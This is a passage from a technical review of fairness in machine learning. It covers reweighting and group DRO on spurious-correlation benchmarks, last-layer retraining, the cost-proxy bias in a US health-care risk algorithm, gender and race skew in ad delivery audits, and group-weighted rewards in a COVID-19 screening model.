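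Even with the strong penalty, models were less accurate on new images from small groups than on training images from those groups. In Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group (56 training images) and 1 point for the largest (3,498). Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

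*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* also uses a result about linear models to explain why the effect of fixed weights fades. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, long training on log loss moves the model's boundary towards the one with the widest margin (the greatest distance to the nearest examples). That boundary depends only on where the examples lie, so giving some of them more weight does not move it. A penalty on large parameters restores the effect of the weights, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not, although engineers often use the two interchangeably.

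Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, kept the equal group weights and varied the size of the network. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group. Wide networks that fitted every training image misclassified more than 60% of it, although their average error was lower. They argue that a network can fit Waterbirds by learning the background and memorising the 240 exceptions. Relying on the birds instead would leave more images to memorise if the birds are harder to tell apart than the backgrounds.

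In the simulations, increasing model size stopped being harmful when the groups were equally large or when the irrelevant feature carried no information, so the weakness of the reweighted loss also depended on the data. Discarding examples from the large groups worked much better than reweighting in these large networks, even when it left less than 5% of the data. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, but discarding removes examples from which a network could learn the shortcut.

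### Whether balanced data can replace a special objective

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with two simple ways of balancing the groups. One discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, and the other draws from each group equally often during training. Discarding left 224 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 in CelebA. The paper also used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of an identity such as "Muslim" or "female" correlate with the label "toxic". The table gives worst-group accuracy.

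| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Discarding down to equal groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Drawing equally from groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 69.9% | 78.0% |

Outside MultiNLI, the differences between the three methods that use group labels were small enough to be due to chance. Discarding data also made training seven times faster than with group DRO, and removing the regularisation lowered its score by 1.5 points on average, compared with 10 for group DRO. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) supports discarding data with a proof that balancing helps one kind of linear classifier when extreme feature values are common.

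MultiNLI is the exception because its misleading clue appears in only 7% of the training pairs, so a model must learn much more than the clue to do well. Cutting the groups to equal size leaves about 9,000 of the 206,000 pairs. Group DRO can penalise reliance on the clue without discarding the other examples.

Ordinary training reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, compared with 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues' test. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, including learning rate and batch size, and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. The rule for choosing among trained models therefore acts as a further objective, even when the loss is the ordinary one.

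*SAGE* (2026) lists a similar difference for Just Train Twice, a method that trains one model briefly and then trains a second on data that repeats the examples the first misclassified. The method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% with group labels in the validation data and 40.6% without them.

Methods that don't use group labels in training have to estimate which examples belong to the minority. In one such method, Do and colleagues train a classifier to exaggerate the bias, then give more weight to images for which it assigns the correct label a low probability. On a set of distorted photographs in which only 0.5% of the images did not follow the misleading pattern, this raised accuracy from 28% to 46%.

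### What ordinary training learns

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks that classify waterbirds by their background have usually learned to recognise the birds too. They trained networks on versions of the Waterbirds dataset in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images, then tested them on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

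| Background matches the bird in training | Tested on land and water backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background could recognise birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. Its last layer relied too heavily on the background. As an invented example, suppose the bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, the background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the last layer adds twice the bird feature to three times the background feature. A waterbird on land scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. With weights of 3 and 1, it would score 3 − 1 = 2 and be classified correctly. In the real networks, the score was similarly close to the sum of one score for the bird and another for the background.

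Kirichenko and colleagues propose training a network in the ordinary way, then replacing its last layer with a new one fitted to a small balanced set of images that the network has not seen. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both, as expected, because the background is useful evidence when the test images have the same mix as the training images. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that such reliance on an irrelevant feature can lower the ordinary test loss. The ordinary objective rewards this reliance, so it does not show that training has failed.

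Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, gave networks trained with group DRO the same new last layer. These networks reached 90% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.1% for networks trained the ordinary way. Across all the datasets, special objectives added at most 1 or 2 points once the last layer was replaced. Most of the benefit of group DRO had therefore come from a better last layer, which can also be trained on a small balanced dataset.

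The original network and its pretraining mattered more. A standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, reached 88.2% on Waterbirds with a new last layer, although its other layers had never been trained on Waterbirds images. A larger network with more pretraining reached 97.2%. Training on Waterbirds may therefore contribute little to the good bird features, and Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as a main test of what networks learn. On CelebA and the other collections, training on the task did improve the features.

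Last-layer retraining can also work without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pictures with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object below. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a new last layer could recover the harder object almost perfectly. When it matched every time, recovery failed for the hardest objects. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), however, proves that a simple two-layer network quickly learns the misleading feature and barely learns the relevant one. Last-layer retraining should therefore work when the shortcut has exceptions or the network already has good features, but there is less reason to expect it to work otherwise.

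### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Researchers still use the same datasets and baseline methods, though the scores are now weaker evidence about objectives than they once were. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives group DRO a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, whereas *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists 86.5% and 88.3%. A 2024 method in the second paper's comparison reaches 93.5% and 92.0%. The two Waterbirds scores for group DRO differ by 4.1 points, while the 2024 method beats the higher one by only 2.9. Izmailov and colleagues had already reached 97.2% and 92.2% in 2022 with a stronger pretrained network and ordinary training.

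Scores on CivilComments have changed less. Group DRO scored 69.9% on its worst group in 2021 and 69.0% in the October 2026 comparison. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tests other kinds of image, including photographs of skin, where the misleading clues come from how the picture was taken. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) improves the last-layer approach by rescaling a network's features before fitting the last layer.

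*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) shows that weighting cannot make up for groups missing from the training data. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 82% when the Waterbirds training set included all four groups, but 28% without the two minority groups, because it had no examples from them to weight. New images with swapped backgrounds can supply the missing examples, and so can a small balanced set used to train the last layer.

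### Compression, privacy and architecture

Several experiments support Hooker's point that technical choices made for other reasons can shift errors onto small groups. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment with ordinary training on Waterbirds, the strong penalty lowered average accuracy by less than 2 points and worst-group accuracy by 39 points. Random erasing, a common technique that blanks out part of each training image, had a similar but milder effect in Izmailov and colleagues' tests. They suggest that the blank patch covers the small bird more often than the large background, which pushes the network to rely on the background.

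Compression shrinks a network and reduces the computation it needs, for example by setting most of its parameters to zero. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues compressed networks that recognised blond hair in CelebA. Overall accuracy barely changed, but errors rose disproportionately in groups with few examples. The loss and the data were the same, so the reduced capacity caused the extra errors.

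Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The usual method caps how far each example can move the parameters in a training step and then adds random noise. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that this reduces accuracy more for underrepresented groups. Their gender classifier had a wider accuracy gap between white and Black faces when trained with differential privacy than when trained without it.

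The cap alone can produce such a gap. In the earlier example of one prediction for two groups, suppose everyone's value is exactly their group's average, 10 or 20. Squared error pulls the prediction towards each person in proportion to their distance from it, so the prediction settles at 11. If training caps each pull at its strength at a distance of 1, the prediction settles at about 10.1. The cap is nominally part of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, but here it has the same effect as a different loss.

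Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2023) make the strongest claim for architecture in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*. They searched automatically for face-recognition networks that were both accurate and similarly reliable for men and women. The networks they found did better on both measures than standard designs, including those with added bias-reduction methods. But their search also varied the loss, the optimiser and the learning rate, so the improvement cannot be credited to the architecture alone.

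## Studies of deployed systems

Researchers who study a deployed system cannot choose its label, loss or training data, and companies seldom publish these. Outsiders usually see only the system's decisions. In one study of American health care, however, the researchers had the model's inputs and outputs and knew what its developers had trained it to predict.

### A health-care model that predicted cost instead of illness

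Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the largest of these tools. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

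The researchers obtained records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Each year the software computed a risk score for every patient from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

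Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This count covers only recorded illness, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so it may understate the gap. Health measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

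The software used a proxy label, each patient's cost in the following year, and its predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes.

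Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition a white patient has and $1,500 on each one a Black patient has. A white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four both cost $6,000 a year. A perfect predictor of cost would give them the same score, although the Black patient is sicker.

To estimate how many Black patients missed out, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next two candidates were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better model would probably not reach that figure, because the simulation used illnesses that became known only after the scoring and never replaced a white patient with a sicker white patient.

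Retraining gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
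| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme. The patients it selected also had almost as much avoidable cost, the spending that such programmes can hope to prevent. A health system that cared only about saving money would therefore have had little reason to prefer total cost as the label.

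Doctors made the final decisions, but they barely corrected the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a new label that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the same sample, features and training process, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

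### Whether a proxy label is a fault of the data or the objective

Obermeyer and colleagues argue that "we must change the data we feed the algorithm", meaning the labels, and that developers don't need a new fitting procedure. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* also treats the case as one of systematically distorted labels. It presents a tool, AEquity, that tries to identify the least biased of several available labels from a small sample, in this case 1,024 patients. On this reading, spending understates Black patients' need, much as the records in the blood-test example were too low for group B. If the health system had spent equally on equally sick people, the same software with the same objective would not have produced this bias.

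The argument for blaming the objective begins with the accuracy of the cost records, which showed what the health system actually spent. The insurance claims also contained diagnoses, but the developers used these as features and chose to predict cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* blames this mismatch between target and proxy, and argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label because cost is well measured. The usual repairs to a dataset would also fail. In the example with two $6,000 patients, collecting more records or balancing the races would not change the best prediction, because $6,000 is the correct cost for both.

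Each side can name a single change that would remove the bias. If the health system spent $2,000 per condition on everyone, the sicker patient's label would rise to $8,000. If the developers predicted the number of conditions, that patient would score four and the other three. Because either change is enough, the evidence cannot determine how much of the bias comes from the data and how much from the objective. The developers could replace the label in existing software, but they could not make hospitals and doctors treat people equally. In practice, a developer who chooses a proxy label is choosing part of the objective.

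A proxy label also affects which features are worth including. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this for the same care programmes. Suppose living far from a clinic reduces what a patient costs but not how much care they need. Adding distance as a feature then improves the prediction of cost but worsens the selection of patients for the programmes.

### How the price of attention skews an audience

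Online advertising can produce a gap between groups even if no prediction about either group is wrong. In *Algorithmic bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. They attribute the gap to competition among advertisers for young women's attention, which makes it more expensive. According to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, women aged 25 to 34 are in particular demand. Because the delivery system favored cheaper views, it showed the advertisement to more men.

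Suppose prices are fixed, 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online, and both groups are equally likely to click. Showing an advertisement costs 1 cent per man and 2 cents per woman. A system that maximizes clicks on a $10 budget would show it to all the men and none of the women. It would show it to women first only if they were more than twice as likely to click. An advertiser who insisted on equal numbers would reach about 333 of each, a third fewer people in total.

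In this example the skew depends on the budget. A budget of $20 reaches all the men and 500 women, and $30 reaches everyone. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this prediction on Facebook by running identical advertisements, targeted at the same audience, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The people who saw them were more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high ones. Only the budget differed, so this is good evidence that prices can skew delivery, and it supports Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation.

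Advertisers' bids are also data in a loose sense, because the system takes them as inputs. But they accurately reflect what advertisers will pay, so correcting errors in the data would not change them. The system leaves women out because its objective counts a click the same whoever makes it and has no penalty for an uneven audience.

### How predicted interest skews an audience

Two advertisements with the same budget and target audience can reach different people, and price cannot explain the difference. When a user opens a page, Facebook holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The highest bid does not necessarily win, because Facebook combines the bid with an estimate of how likely people are to act on the advertisement and a judgement of its quality and relevance to that user.

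Suppose a timber company and its rivals each offer $1 per click, and the platform ranks advertisements by expected payment. It predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click on the timber company's job advertisement, so showing it is worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If the best rival advertisement is worth 1.5 cents for everybody, the job advertisement wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. If equal numbers of men and women had seen it, women would have made a third of the clicks. The auction turns a moderate difference in predicted interest into complete exclusion, much as the hospital's cut-off did with risk. Because women never see the advertisement, the system also collects no new evidence about their interest in the job.

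Ali and colleagues ran pairs of advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience more than 75% male, and one for cosmetics reached an audience more than 90% female. The picture had the largest effect. With a blank image and no text, the audiences were 48% and 40% male, respectively, and adding a headline and text hardly changed these shares.

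Users could still have caused the skew if men had clicked on the first few bodybuilding advertisements and Facebook had then shown the advertisements to more men. To rule this out, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the picture. In the test that targeted all American users, the audience was about 58% male for the invisible masculine pictures and 44% male for the feminine ones. Visible versions gave much the same result. Since people could not tell the white squares apart, their reactions could not have caused the difference. Facebook's software must have classified the pictures and estimated in advance who would find them relevant.

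Ali and colleagues also advertised 11 occupations on Facebook, with five pictures for each, to one audience in North Carolina. Facebook doesn't report the race of an audience, so they chose Black voters from some regions of the state and white voters from others, and inferred race from location. The advertisements for timber jobs reached an audience that was more than 90% male and more than 70% white, while those for janitors reached one that was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. For housing advertisements, the estimated share of Black users in the audience ranged from 51% to more than 72%. The advertisements within each test faced the same competition from other advertisers, so competition could not explain the differences.

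These figures describe the researchers' own advertisements, and advertisements from other employers might reach different audiences. Ali and colleagues also distinguish skew from discrimination. A mostly female audience for a cosmetics advertisement probably has no legal consequences, but American law prohibits discrimination in the marketing of jobs, housing and credit.

### Separating qualifications from other causes

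A platform accused of discrimination could reply that its software sends job advertisements to qualified people. Title VII, the American law on employment discrimination, allows preferences based on genuine requirements of a job. If more men than women in the audience have forestry experience, showing an advertisement for a timber job mostly to men might be lawful.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to rule out this explanation. They advertised pairs of jobs that required similar qualifications but came from employers or industries with different proportions of women. If delivery depended only on qualifications, both advertisements in a pair should reach about the same proportion of women. They ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with neutral text and pictures.

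They also varied the objective. Advertisers can ask for an ad to be shown to people likely to take an action such as applying (conversions) or to as many people as possible (reach). The table gives the number of runs in which the two audiences differed significantly in their proportion of women.

| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women | Facebook, conversions | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversions |
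|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Facebook's delivery of the advertisements followed the gender makeup of the existing workforce. Domino's drivers are 98% male, while more than half of Instacart's are women, and Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to a larger share of men. The LinkedIn results are weaker evidence because LinkedIn doesn't report gender. Imana and colleagues had to infer it from location, which was unavailable for 31% to 43% of the views in the runs for which they give figures. In one pair of driver advertisements, they could assign a gender to 474 views of one and 426 of the other. At that sample size, a gap of less than about 6.5 percentage points would not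 be statistically significant, so LinkedIn may have a small skew that the test missed.

The gap narrowed for all three jobs when the advertiser asked for reach instead of conversions. This is a rare test of a changed objective in a deployed system, although the researchers ran the two versions at different times. The gap did not disappear, perhaps because Facebook also considers relevance when an advertiser asks for reach. Imana and colleagues argue that the remaining gap is Facebook's responsibility, since the advertiser had asked only for as many views as possible. If the gap had appeared only with conversions, Facebook could have said it was following the advertiser's instructions.

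### What outside audits can establish

Auditors of a closed platform don't know how many men and women were online or what rival advertisers were bidding, so an audience that is 60% male may not be the result of bias. If they run two advertisements together and one reaches an audience that is 60% male and the other an audience that is 45% male, those conditions cannot explain the difference. But the comparison does not establish what the proportion should have been, so the first advertisement may be reaching too few women or the second too few men.

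An audit can sometimes also identify the component responsible, as the transparent pictures did for Facebook's automatic scoring. It is much harder to learn why that component behaves as it does. Imana and colleagues rule out qualifications as an explanation, but their method cannot separate the two explanations they say remain, optimisation for engagement and training on biased data.

The timber example shows why. One platform correctly predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women would click on the advertisement. On another, 2% of both would click, but the model also predicts 1% for women because the company trained it on old records from when fewer women wanted such jobs. Both platforms show the advertisement only to men, so the advertiser receives identical statistics. Better data would fix the second platform but not the first, which would need a different objective. To distinguish them,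 someone would have to show the advertisement to a random sample of men and women and compare their clicks with the predictions. An ordinary advertiser can neither order random delivery nor see the predictions.

Closed data also limit which standard of fairness an audit can apply. Testing equal opportunity requires knowing which users were qualified for a job and whether they saw the advertisement. Imana and colleagues had no access to users' profiles, so they could control for qualifications only through their choice of jobs. The researchers in the health-care study could compare each score with the patient's later illness and cost, then retrain the model on a different label, so their explanation is much more specific than any in the advertising studies.

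Ali and colleagues suggested that platforms could switch off optimisation for some advertisements, list jobs and housing separately, or constrain delivery to meet a fairness standard. Meta, which owns Facebook, later built a system to reduce delivery gaps for such advertisements in the United States. In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness ran tests in several countries and found that advertisements for mechanics went mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. Its findings led to complaints by Dutch and French rights groups.

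In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had failed to show that its advertising algorithm does not discriminate by gender, and said that Meta must revise it, according to an article on WebJosh. On 10 October 2025, France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, found that the system treated Facebook users differently because of their gender and that this was indirect discrimination, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports. The watchdog recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies take measures to make job advertisements non-discriminatory, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Meta rejected the ruling.

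The Dutch decision partly overcomes the limits of outside audits because it required an explanation from the company that holds the data and the code. Indirect discrimination also concerns the effect of an apparently neutral practice, so a complainant can win without proving whether Facebook's training data or its objective directed the ads for mechanics' jobs to men.

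## A trial of group-weighted rewards in medical classification

Researchers who train their own model can change its objective, which outside auditors of a platform cannot do. In *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a model that screens emergency patients for COVID-19. They changed the objective by giving larger rewards for correct answers about patients from small ethnic groups, hoping to bring the groups' error rates closer together.

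### How classification becomes reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and a sequence of steps is an episode. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less.

Yang and colleagues treat a patient's record as the state and a diagnosis as the action. The reward is positive if the diagnosis matches the recorded label and negative if it doesn't. The next state is the next patient in a shuffled list.

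Suppose a correct diagnosis gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. For a patient with a 60% risk of having the disease, answering "positive" gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while answering "negative" gets −0.2. The best policy is to answer "positive" whenever the risk is above 50%, which is also the best policy under a loss that counts errors.

In this task, the diagnosis does not affect which patient comes next, and the label determines the reward for either answer, so a suitable loss could achieve at the optimum anything that a reward could. Reinforcement learning is usually used for harder problems, in which actions affect what happens next and the model receives only the reward for the action it took.

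### Why reward shaping cannot change the best policy

Engineers often add rewards to help a model learn faster, a practice known as reward shaping, but the added rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

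Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which additions are safe. Assign every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add this amount to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The best policy then stays the same, because the additions cancel over an episode. The first step adds γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁), which cancels the γΦ(*s*₁) from the first. If the final state has a potential of zero, the additions sum to −Φ(*s*₀) whatever the model does. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without more knowledge of the task.

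The theorem is easy to see in classification, where the same patient comes next after either diagnosis. The shaping term therefore adds the same amount to both diagnoses and cannot make one more attractive. It may still affect a model that has not finished learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such shaping has the same effect on learning as starting from different estimates of each action's value. It might therefore reduce a bias that comes from incomplete training. A reward meant to remove a bias from the best policy has to change the reward for one diagnosis relative to the other. In work on fairness, "reward shaping" usually means this second kind of change.

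### The reward and the training procedure

The reward in the COVID-19 trial depends on whether the model's answer is correct:

- A correct answer earns λₘ, which is larger the rarer the patient's group *m* is in the training data.
- A wrong answer costs λₖ, which is larger the rarer the patient's true label *k* is.

Each weight is inversely proportional to the number of patients in that group or with that label. Yang and colleagues scale the group weights so that their squares add up to one, and do the same for the label weights. They apply the group weights only to correct answers because they consider fairness irrelevant if the diagnosis is wrong.

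Suppose that 11.1% of patients have COVID-19, and that the majority group makes up 80% of the data and the minority group 20%. The reward for a correct answer is 0.24 for a majority patient and 0.97 for a minority patient. The penalty is 0.99 for missing a case and 0.12 for a false alarm.

An episode ends when the model has seen all the patients or misses a case of COVID-19. Missing a case therefore also loses the model any rewards it would have received for later patients, but these count for little because the discount factor is only 0.1. The model starts by guessing at random, so at a prevalence of 11.1% its first episodes last about 18 patients on average.

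The model is a Q-network, a neural network that estimates the reward for each diagnosis, including later rewards discounted by a factor γ. Training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and a target, the reward received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Because the mean minimises squared error, the network at the optimum predicts the expected reward. It chooses the diagnosis with the higher prediction.

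The network has one hidden layer. Two output streams separately estimate how valuable a state is and how much better one diagnosis is than the other. A second copy of the network helps compute the targets, which prevents overoptimistic estimates. Training takes 120,000 steps, during which the share of random guesses falls from 100% to 1%.

### How the reward changes the cut-off for each group

The reward formula determines how high a patient's risk must be before "positive" becomes the better answer. Leave aside discounting and the early end of episodes, and let *p* be the risk. Let λ₀ be the cost of a false alarm and λ₁ the cost of a missed case. On average, "positive" earns *p*λₘ − (1 − *p*)λ₀ and "negative" earns (1 − *p*)λₘ − *p*λ₁. The first is larger when

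*p* > (λₘ + λ₀)/(2λₘ + λ₀ + λ₁).

In the example with an 80/20 split, the cut-offs are about 23% for the majority and 36% for the minority. Accounting for discounting and early endings would lower both by only about half a percentage point, even for a model that was always right.

The reward therefore makes the model less likely to diagnose COVID-19 in the minority. Most patients in either group are healthy, so a larger reward for correct answers mostly rewards identifying healthy people correctly. The cut-off equals the prevalence, 11.1%, when λₘ is close to zero, and rises towards 50% as λₘ grows.

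Using different cut-offs can create a gap in detection rates between groups with identical risks. Suppose that in each group 5% of patients have an 80% risk, 20% have a 30% risk and the rest have a 1.5% risk. With a cut-off of 23% for the majority and 36% for the minority, the model flags patients with a 30% risk only in the majority. It therefore finds 90% of cases in the majority and 36% in the minority, whereas a single cut-off would give equal rates. The reward weights the groups but does not compare their error rates, so it does not optimise for equalised odds.

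The real training data were far more lopsided than 80/20. *Algorithmic Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Yang, 2024) gives the number of patients in each ethnic group. The weights and cut-offs in the table follow from those counts and from the 1,672 positive cases among the 14,949 patients.

| Group | Training patients | Reward for a correct answer | Cut-off for "positive" |
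|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14,293 | 0.003 | 11% |
| South Asian | 370 | 0.11 | 18% |
| Black | 243 | 0.17 | 20% |
| Chinese | 43 | 0.98 | 36% |

The reward for a correct answer is more than 300 times as large for a Chinese patient as for a white patient. But the network's features were blood tests and vital signs, so it could apply different cut-offs to different ethnic groups only as far as these features reveal ethnicity. If they revealed nothing about ethnicity, the network would have to use a single cut-off of about 12% for everyone.

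Yang and colleagues compared this model with one that lacked group weights. According to Yang's thesis, the comparison model's reward was λₖ for a correct answer and −λₖ for a wrong one, where λₖ depended on how rare the label was. Its cut-off for every group is the prevalence, about 11%. The model with group weights has no label weights on correct answers, so the two models differ in more than the group weights. If the features carried no information about ethnicity, the models' best policies would still be almost the same, and a large difference in fairness would have to come from the course of training or from chance.

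### Results at three other hospital groups

Yang and colleagues trained the models on patients from Oxford's hospitals and tested them on 29,103 patients in Portsmouth, 8,730 in Birmingham and 1,131 in Bedfordshire. The training data from the first wave of the pandemic included only confirmed cases, because many other patients had not been tested. They tuned each model's cut-off on a separate set of Oxford patients so that the model would find 90% of cases.

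They also trained an ordinary neural network and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, each with and without weights for rare ethnic groups. They trained another network adversarially, penalising it when a separate network could infer a patient's ethnicity from its output.

To measure equalised odds across several groups, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates and of their false positive rates. A standard deviation of zero means that the rate is the same in every group. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the model classifies as healthy.

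| Site and model | True positive spread, points | False positive spread, points | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, group weights | 4.7 | 3.7 | 51.2% | 83.4% |
| Portsmouth, no group weights | 4.8 | 3.1 | 51.8% | 83.8% |
| Portsmouth, ordinary network | 6.6 | 2.8 | 63.1% | 87.5% |
| Birmingham, group weights | 5.7 | 4.1 | 57.4% | 84.9% |
| Birmingham, no group weights | 15.5 | 4.4 | 53.8% | 83.4% |
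| Birmingham, ordinary network | 6.9 | 5.2 | 66.7% | 86.8% |
| Bedfordshire, group weights | 3.0 | 1.0 | 69.1% | 92.3% |
| Bedfordshire, no group weights | 5.5 | 5.7 | 66.8% | 89.8% |
| Bedfordshire, ordinary network | 5.9 | 3.9 | 80.3% | 91.2% |

Group weights cut the true positive spread by nearly ten points in Birmingham but hardly changed it in Portsmouth. The ordinary network had a spread of only 6.9 points in Birmingham without any correction for ethnicity, so much of the apparent gain there comes from how badly the comparison model did.

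The Birmingham figure also depends on very few patients. Only 41 of the patients there were Chinese, and about 4% of all the Birmingham patients had COVID-19, so probably only one or two of the Chinese patients had it. Suppose two did, and the model found 88% of cases in each of the other three groups. The spread would be 5.2 points if the model found both Chinese cases and 16.5 points if it found one, so a single patient could account for the whole improvement. Yang and colleagues report confidence intervals and significance tests for accuracy but not for the spreads.

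The increase in false alarms is clearer. In Birmingham, the model with group weights found about two more cases than the ordinary network and raised about 780 more false alarms. In Portsmouth, it found about 20 fewer cases and raised about 3,300 more false alarms. The comparison model without group weights had similarly low specificity, so the group weights did not cause most of this increase. Yang and colleagues warn that low specificity strains hospitals through extra tests, expense and anxiety for patients. Other ways of reducing bias can reduce performance less. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* reports AUCs within one percentage point of the original models', although on a different task.

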